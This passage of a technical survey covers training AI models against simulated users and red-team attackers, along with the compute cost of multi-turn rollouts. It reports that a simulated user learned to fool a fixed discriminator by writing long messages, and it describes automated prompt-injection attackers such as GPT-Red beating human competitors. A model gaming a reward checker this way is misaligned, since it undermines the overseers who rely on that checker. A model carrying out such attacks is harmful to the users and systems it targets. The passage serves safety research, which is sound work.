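Calibration raised the editing score by 8.5 points, far more than the variation between runs. The 2.2-point gain in mathematics, about four problems out of 200, could be due to chance. Calibration also cut the average length of the assistant's output in editing from about 4,000 tokens to 2,270. Compared with training on fixed histories, the calibrated version scored 6.5 points higher in mathematics but only 0.8 higher in editing.

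The conversations that Wang and colleagues used for calibration, 1,860 for mathematics and 16,028 for editing, came from the larger Qwen3-235B, not people, although they present calibration as a way to match human behavior. Since that model also played the user in the final test, calibration made the training user more like the test user. The experiment is good evidence that a mismatch between the training and test users can ruin interactive training, but it does not show that calibration made the simulated user more like a person.

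### Simulated users trained on real conversations

Fine-tuning on real messages makes a simulated user sound natural, but it can also make the user lose track of the task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. Their model, UserLM-2.0, started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, and then trained with GRPO on the reward

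$$r = q\,(c + n + e)$$

The quality check q is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself or takes on the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage c is the share of the user's detailed requirements that come up in the conversation. The simulated user sees only a general description of its goal, so it can't get full coverage by reciting a list of requirements. The term n is 1 if the messages pass as real, and e rewards ending the conversation at the right time.

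A separate classifier, the discriminator, decides whether the messages pass as real. Let P(u) be the probability that real users write a series of messages u, and Q(u) the probability that the simulated user does. With equal numbers of real and simulated examples, an ideal discriminator would estimate the chance that u is real as

$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+Q(u)}$$

The reward requires a discriminator score of at least one half, so a message u passes only when real users write it at least as often as the simulated user does. This discourages the simulated user from overusing any message. A fixed discriminator can't do this for long, because the simulated user's distribution Q changes during training. When Gul and colleagues kept the discriminator fixed, the simulated user learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing long messages in short conversations, so they retrained the discriminator every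 25 steps.

UserLM-2.0 produced a valid conversation for 46.2% of the test goals, compared with 14.1% for the strongest earlier user simulator. A valid conversation had to cover at least 80% of the requirements, end properly and pass as natural, which only required fooling one of three detectors. Even so, only 10.2% of conversations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong assistant instructed to play a user, passed as natural.

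Simulated users can also sound natural but make different decisions from real users. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used customer-service conversations in which the merchant's agent wanted the user's contact details. Real users gave them 51.2% of the time. When general-purpose models played the users, the rate ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%, depending on the model.

TRACER learns from 8,040 real conversations, first by imitation and then by reinforcement. At each turn, the simulated user also writes a score for how willing it is to proceed. The reward compares the final score and the whole sequence of scores with those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred for a real user. The comparison can stretch one sequence to match the pace of the other, so a simulated sequence of 2, 3, 5 matches a real sequence of 2, 3, 3, 5 exactly, apart from a penalty for being one turn shorter.

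The 7-billion-parameter version of TRACER beat the best baseline by 11.4 points on a measure of whether simulated users made the same final decision as real ones. People asked to tell its conversations from real ones did little better than chance. In safety training, the corresponding decision is whether a user who has been refused leaves, accepts an alternative or keeps pressing. A developer could use the same approach to make simulated users do each as often as real users do, but TRACER has learned only how customers respond to merchants.

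Naous and colleagues tested whether simulated users complain at the same points as real ones, using an F1 score that penalizes both missed and unnecessary complaints. Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model raised its score from 57.3 to 72.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.0 with instructions alone, higher than every fine-tuned model, although its wording was less like that of real users. The best model for deciding when to complain may therefore not be the best one for writing the complaint.

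Some work has instead tried to make simulated users consistent. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to play a patient, a student and a social chat partner without contradicting themselves or dropping the role. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Safety training needs such consistency so that simulated attackers keep pursuing their harmful goals, but a simulated patient can be consistent without resembling any real patient.

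### Ordinary users and attackers need different standards

A simulated user that perfectly matched the population of real users would still be a poor red-team model. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a certain attack, and the attack works half the time. A training run with 10,000 realistic conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. In a product with ten million conversations a day, the attack would occur about 100 times daily and succeed about 50 times.

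The two kinds of simulated user therefore have different objectives:

$$\text{ordinary user: } Q \approx P \qquad\qquad \text{red-team model: } \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\; c(u)\,f(u)$$

For an attack u, f(u) is the chance that the assistant fails and c(u) is how much harm the failure would cause. The second objective does not include how often real people try the attack. A discriminator like the one in UserLM-2.0 would hinder a red-team model, because the model would get no naturalness reward for any attack it used more often than real people do.

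An attacker still has to be realistic in one respect, because its attacks should belong to 𝒰, the set of attacks a real person could carry out. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* rejects prompt injections that change parts of the system an outsider couldn't reach, and conversational attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. The rule for conversations has to be loose enough to allow odd ones that nobody has had yet but someone could.

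A developer should also judge ordinary simulated users and red-team models by different tests. An ordinary simulated user should ask, complain and give up about as often as real users do. A red-team model should find many different serious failures, including the ones that skilled people find. Its success rate is not an estimate of how often the assistant will fail in use, because the failure rate in use also depends on how common such attacks are.

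Current data are better suited to simulating ordinary users than hostile ones. Gul et al. and Naous et al. both trained only on WildChat conversations that had passed a toxicity filter. Their simulated users can learn how people ask for a shorter essay or reject broken code, but the filter probably removed many of the hostile conversations that a safety trainer would most like to reproduce. These models could still play the users in the harmless half of the training mix, where realistic terseness and annoyance would help prevent over-refusal.

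### Tests with human attackers

The best evidence on human attackers concerns prompt injection. *GPT-Red* used scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people tried to make AI agents follow planted instructions. Against GPT-5.1, its trained attacker succeeded in far more scenarios than the human competitors did. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that the trained attacker would not generate.

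OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 and replayed the human attacks from the competition against it. After correcting one grading mistake, the researchers found that none of them worked. This shows that training with an automated attacker can protect against attacks that people wrote. But the recorded attacks could not adapt to GPT-5.6, whereas a person who saw an attack fail would try something else, so the test has the same weakness as training on fixed transcripts.

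These results also provide little evidence about manipulative conversations. GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and on requests for disallowed content than on prompt injection. The tests of *SaFeR-Steer*, MTSA and TAD-Align used stored conversations or automated attackers. Apparently, no published study has had people try, in live conversations, to get harmful answers from a model trained this way for safety.

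Such a study could adapt Suh and colleagues' design. It would train separate copies of one model with a prompted user, a user fine-tuned on real messages, a red-team model and a mixture of these. Experienced red-teamers would then attack each version without knowing which it was, with equal time and the freedom to change their approach. A second group of people would make harmless but sensitive requests to measure over-refusal. Some of them should be curt or annoyed, since prompted users rarely are.

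Developers with deployed assistants could use their own logs to partly check how closely simulated users match real ones. They could count how many real users leave after a refusal, repeat the request, add a reason or become angry, and compare these rates with those of the simulated users. Developers would need to repeat the comparison after each new version, because the logs would only cover reactions to the deployed assistant's refusals.

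## Compute cost compared with fixed transcripts

On-policy training has the simulated user and the policy write new conversations for every batch instead of using stored ones. The amount of extra work depends on whether it is measured in tokens, arithmetic operations or waiting time.

### Tokens written

Suppose a trainer generates K conversations per seed, each with H assistant turns, and an assistant reply has a tokens and a user message u tokens. The number of tokens the models write is

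$$\text{full rollouts: } K\,H\,(a+u) \qquad\qquad \text{last reply on a fixed transcript: } K\,a$$

For 8 conversations of 5 turns each, with 300 tokens per reply and 60 per user message, full rollouts generate 14,400 tokens, six times the 2,400 generated when training only on the last reply. Generating the shared opening message once instead of 8 times would save 420 tokens in the full rollouts.

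However, the policy trains on 40 replies in the rollouts and only 8 with the fixed transcript. Each trained reply takes 360 tokens in the rollouts and 300 with the fixed transcript, a ratio of only 1.2. This is the fairer figure if the policy learns as much from early replies as from late ones. If it learns nothing from early replies, for example because it always handles the first request well, the ratio is 6. A judge that gives one score per conversation produces eight scores in both cases, but in the rollouts those scores are spread over 40 replies.

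Tied scores change the comparison again, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same. Suppose the policy has an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn. With fixed transcripts, about 15% of groups of eight final replies contain both successes and failures, so each useful group takes about 16,100 tokens. A whole five-turn conversation fails 9.6% of the time, so about 55% of groups are useful, at about 26,000 tokens each. The ratio of conversation tokens to fixed-transcript tokens falls from 6 to 1.6. But a trainer can choose stored transcripts whose last message is unusually hard to handle, which would make more of the fixed groups useful and raise the ratio.

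The update takes about the same compute with either method. An ordinary training program runs the model over the whole conversation, which has 1,800 tokens here, to compute the probability of the final reply, even when 1,500 of those tokens are a stored history used only as context.

### Tokens read

The models also have to read. Before its reply at turn t, the policy needs t user messages and its own t − 1 earlier replies. If it rereads everything each time, it reads

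$$K\left[\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\,u + \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,a\right]$$

tokens, or 31,200 in the example. The simulated user reads another 28,800 before its four later messages, not counting its instructions. A judge that scores each finished conversation once reads 14,400 tokens, and a judge that scores after every turn reads 43,200. The total is five to seven times the number of tokens written, and it grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. With ten turns, the policy alone would read 134,400 tokens.

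Caching removes most of this repeated reading. When a language model processes a token, it computes internal vectors that it reuses for every later token. A server can keep these vectors between turns and process only the new message. The policy then reads 2,400 tokens instead of 31,200, because its own replies are already in the cache, and the simulated user reads 9,600 instead of 28,800. On a fixed transcript, all eight samples share one history, so the policy reads its 1,500 tokens only once.

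The cache works only while the earlier text stays exactly the same. A chat format that deletes old reasoning changes that text, so the server has to reprocess everything after the deletion. The cached vectors also take up GPU memory while the other model writes its message, and they are out of date once an update changes the policy's weights. NVIDIA's NeMo RL code passes the whole history to the generation program at every turn, so any saving depends on that program's cache.

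A short user message can still take a lot of compute if a large model writes it, because the arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 70-billion-parameter simulated user. With full caching and the lengths in the example, the simulated user would write a sixth of the tokens but need about seven times as much arithmetic as the policy, mostly to read the policy's replies. Reading takes less time per token than writing, though, because a model can read many tokens at once.

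### Waiting for the next turn

After the opening message, the policy has to wait for the simulated user to write each new message before it can reply. If both models write 50 tokens a second, a five-turn conversation takes about 35 seconds after the opening message, compared with 6 seconds for a single reply. Extra servers let a trainer run more conversations at the same time, but they don't remove the wait between turns. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a larger example from household tasks in a text world, where one training step has 128 episodes of up to 50 turns. That is up to 6,400 calls to the policy, made in up to 50 successive rounds. Generation takes most of the time in each step, and the update takes only a small part.

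In ordinary synchronous training, the slowest conversation can delay the whole update, leaving most of the GPUs idle until it finishes. *Heddle* (2026) measured rollouts of tool-using agents and found that the slowest took more than four times as long as the median. According to *BatchGen* (2026), rollouts take up 60–80% of the time in reinforcement learning for language models.

Some of this waiting comes from how the program schedules turns. One version of NVIDIA's loop moves the whole batch forward together, so no conversation starts its second turn until every conversation has finished its first. Suppose one conversation needs 2 seconds for its first turn and 10 for its second, and another needs 10 and then 2. This version would take 20 seconds to finish both. NVIDIA's other version runs each conversation independently and would take 12.

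*TAILROLL* (2026) reports measured training times for Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics, where each rollout is one long answer. With a 16,000-token limit on answers, a training step took 3,135 seconds, of which rollouts took 1,946. Changing how slow rollouts were handled cut the rollout time to 1,287 seconds and the whole step by 22%. With an 8,000-token limit, the same changes cut the step from 976 seconds to 770. These runs had no simulated user, so the times don't show how long a five-turn safety rollout would take.

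In the 8,000-token test, simply ending the slowest rollouts early saved slightly more rollout time than the full method did. This would be risky in safety training, because the longest conversations are often those with the most persistent users, and cutting them off loses the late turns that multi-turn training is supposed to cover.

### Asynchronous rollouts

A trainer can avoid most of the waiting by updating the policy on finished conversations while others are still running. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that nearly all of that model's reinforcement learning normally runs this way. Its developers first tried adding new work one full batch at a time, which made the training metrics swing sharply. They then added a new prompt whenever a GRPO group finished, but a single slow rollout could hold up its group and delay new prompts.

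Asynchronous training makes the data slightly off-policy. If a conversation spans two updates and continues with the newest weights each time, three versions of the policy have written parts of it. The first version may have given the list in the doctor's letter example, and the third must then continue the conversation even though it would no longer give the list. If the original version instead writes the whole conversation, the data is consistent but two updates old when it is used for training.

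Systems differ in how much off-policy data they accept. *DARTS* (2026) covers partial rollout, which stops a batch once it has enough finished samples and resumes the unfinished ones in a later iteration. It describes the resulting off-policy data as negligible, but warns that fully asynchronous training can become unstable and produce a worse model. *DORA* (2026) runs several versions of the policy at once and limits how old they can be. RollPacker keeps the data on-policy by starting more prompts than it needs and handling the slow ones separately.

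Slightly old data may not harm safety training, since AdvGame worked much better when its data were not strictly on-policy. But AdvGame trains on single exchanges, and none of this work measured how old the data can be before it harms safety training in longer conversations.

Trainers also have to adjust the schedule during training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rollout lengths change as the policy learns, so a division of GPUs that worked at the start can become inefficient. For example, a policy that learns to refuse may have longer conversations with users who insist and shorter ones with users who give up.

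### The price of branching

Branching gives a trainer more information about individual replies, but the compute required depends heavily on how often the conversation branches. If the policy writes two replies to each user message for five turns, the tree has 2⁵ = 32 complete conversations. It contains 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 assistant replies and 31 user messages, or 20,460 tokens for one seed.

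REFUEL branches once, at a random turn. The first conversation has five assistant turns, and the second needs between one and five new ones, depending on where it branches. A pair therefore averages 5 + 3 = 8 assistant turns, or about 2,820 tokens including the user's messages. In the experiment, many conversations were shorter, so pairs averaged about five assistant turns.

REFUEL uses few tokens per seed but many per trained reply. The eight replies in a five-turn pair produce one comparison, and the policy trains on only the two replies at the branch. REFUEL therefore uses about 1,410 tokens per trained reply, compared with 360 for GRPO. The full tree needs only two replies per comparison because it has a comparison at each of its 31 histories. But all 31 comparisons come from one seed, they share endings, and 16 of them concern the last turn. REFUEL could train on about seven seeds with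 the tokens used for one full tree.

Limiting the size of the search tree keeps compute manageable. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender for safety with a tree search capped at 50 expansions. For a model with about 7 billion parameters, one round of search and training took 1.5 hours on eight H800 GPUs. The default four rounds took 48 GPU-hours, and most of the improvement came in the first two. The trained defender doesn't need the search, so the search adds no compute after training.

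### MTSA's token count

MTSA uses REFUEL's loss to train models against a hostile user. Guo and colleagues compared the compute it needs with the compute needed to train on only the last round of a conversation.

| Method | Tokens in training | Regenerated tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round only | 1,792 | 0 | 1,792 |
| MTSA | 1,176 | 982 | 2,158 |

MTSA used 366 more tokens than the baseline, an increase of 20%. The paper reports 16.96% because it divides the difference by MTSA's total instead of the baseline's.

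Adding the two columns gives training tokens and regenerated tokens equal weight. Guo and colleagues argue that training tokens take more compute. MTSA would use as much compute as the baseline if a training token took about 1.6 times as much as a regenerated one. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of processing it once, so MTSA would need about 16% less arithmetic than the baseline. It could still take longer, because models generate text slowly, one token at a time.

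The table includes the tokens MTSA needs to regenerate part of a conversation, but it also seems to leave out the tokens that the red-team model and the assistant use in the initial conversation. A trainer with stored transcripts doesn't have to generate that conversation. Guo and colleagues list slow online sampling and resampling as a limitation, so a 20% increase probably understates the real difference.

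### Reported hardware

Wang and colleagues used 32 A800 GPUs for interactive training. For each update, they sampled 8,192 conversations, 32 for each of 256 prompts, with up to seven assistant turns each. At the lengths in the worked example, a batch of five-turn conversations would total 14.7 million tokens. Training took about 4 to 8 hours per task for at most 20 updates. Because each update used the whole batch, the policy never trained on conversations from an older version of itself.

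Much of the hardware in such experiments is used for work other than training the policy. Suh and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs: two trained the assistant, two ran the simulated user and four ran the two judges. One run took about three days and produced roughly 100,000 conversations, or a little over 20 GPU-seconds per conversation. They say this is far more compute than similar models need when a program can check the answers. Naous and colleagues used seven GPUs for the assistant and one for a 4-billion-parameter simulated user, with conversations of only three turns.

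| Work | GPUs | Conversations | Reported GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 32 A800 | 8,192 per update, up to 7 turns | 128–256 hours per task |
| Suh and colleagues | 8 A100 | 320 per update, up to 5 turns | About 600 hours per run |
| Naous and colleagues | 8 | 56 per update, 3 turns | Not reported |
| Gao and colleagues, simulated user | 8 H100 | 64,100 pairs per iteration, up to 5 turns | 32 hours for two iterations |
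| Guo and colleagues | 8 A800 | 1,600 goals and prompts per round, up to 5 turns | Not reported |

The GPU-hours aren't directly comparable, because the chips, models and amounts of training differ. Only Guo and colleagues trained for safety. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence of how much compute a large commercial model would need.

### Cheaper arrangements

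A trainer can regenerate the transcripts from time to time instead of after every update. In their REFUEL experiment, Gao and colleagues did this twice, treating the whole dataset as one large batch each time, and each iteration took two hours on eight H100 GPUs. In their other experiment, which generated fresh replies for 32 dialogues at a time, training on the same source of prompts took four days. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the four-day experiment used stored user messages and trained only the model's last four layers, and the two-hour figure may leave out generation. Regenerating less often also means training on transcripts from an older version of the model. This may not have mattered much for REFUEL, because the second regeneration raised the average win rate by only 0.3 points.

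Wang and colleagues suggest distilling the simulated user into a much smaller model. This saves memory and computation, but a smaller model may leave the conversation too early or abandon its goal. *UserProxyBench* (2026) recommends the cheapest simulated user that behaves faithfully enough for the purpose. In tests of seven simulated users with the same customer-service agent, the choice of user changed the average number of agent turns by 26%. Users who disclosed too much let the agent succeed with fewer questions, so using one in training can shorten rollouts by removing questions the policy needs to practice asking. *UserProxyBench* did not train an agent on these conversations, so it doesn't show how much this would hurt the policy.

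Making the small simulated user more realistic takes additional compute. Wang and colleagues' calibration took less than an hour per task on eight GPUs, a small addition to the main training, although a much larger model first had to produce the example conversations. Naous and colleagues used about 88 GPU-hours to fine-tune a simulated user with 12 billion parameters and 208 for one with 27 billion. In TRACER, Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage alone took about 12 hours. A trainer can spread this compute over several assistants by using the same simulated user for all of them.

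Using one model as both attacker and defender saves the memory a second model would need, but the model still has to generate the attacks. For Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues report that self-play took 44–48% more time than training on stored attacks and no extra GPU memory. When they added supervised training on ordinary examples to both methods, the times were almost equal, at 3 hours 32 minutes for self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes for stored attacks. These were single exchanges, so longer conversations would widen the gap. Sharing one model also means training without a separate opponent, and the two roles may interfere with each other.

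A supervised warm start reduces the number of wasted rollouts. If a policy fails in 99% of conversations, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a success, and each useful group takes about 186,000 tokens. If a warm start lowers the failure rate to 60%, nearly every group is useful, and each takes about 14,700 tokens. However, the policy begins by copying another model's replies, and it may not learn to recover from its own mistakes until the live stage. Trainers can also give the attacker a start that takes little compute, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did when they began multi-turn training with an attacker that had already learned from single-turn attacks.

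Wang and colleagues also propose training mostly on stored conversations, with live interaction for only a few critical turns. In the worked example, taking the first three turns from storage and running the last two live would reduce the new tokens needed for eight conversations from 14,400 to 5,280. The policy would learn how a user reacts to its fourth reply, but from a history it might never have produced. If it tends to reveal the list on the second turn, the live turns would start too late to correct that.
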